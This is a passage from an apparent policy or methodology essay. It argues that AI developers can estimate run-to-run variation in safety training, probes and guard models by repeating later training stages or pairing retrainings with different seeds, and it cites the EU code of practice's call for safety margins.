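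The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, calls for companies that sign it to make their evaluations valid and reproducible. For models with systemic risk, it also calls for a safety margin to cover uncertainty in the risk assessment and in how well the safeguards work. A company could apply these principles to a single trained copy. Variation between runs would be a good reason for a wider margin if the company planned to retrain its safeguards without repeating the full assessment.

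### Whether repeated training costs too much

The main objection to repeated runs is that training a frontier model is extremely expensive. A second pretraining run would roughly double the pretraining cost, and the company would deploy only one of the two models. The money might prevent more harm if spent on red-teaming the model the company will release. This objection is right when the decision is about one checkpoint, because the company can test that checkpoint directly.

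The objection that repeated training is too expensive is much weaker for the parts that developers retrain most often. Researchers have trained 100 copies of one probe design and dozens of copies of guard models, and safety training for the small models taught to refuse requests took only a small fraction of the computing used for pretraining. A developer can save the model just before safety training and repeat only that stage. The final training of a frontier model may still be expensive, so the developer may have to repeat only the last part of it or use a smaller model to look for signs of instability. Repeating only the later stages leaves out variation from pretraining, so the developer needs a new estimate of variability when the base model changes.

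A team that retrains regularly can also spread the extra training runs over time. At each retraining, it can train a second copy with a different seed and test both on the same prompts. Each pair provides one independent estimate of the variation between runs. After ten retrainings, the pooled estimate would be about as precise as one from eleven runs trained at once, provided the variation had stayed similar as the recipe changed. To avoid choosing a copy because it scored better by luck, the team can decide before each test which one it will release.
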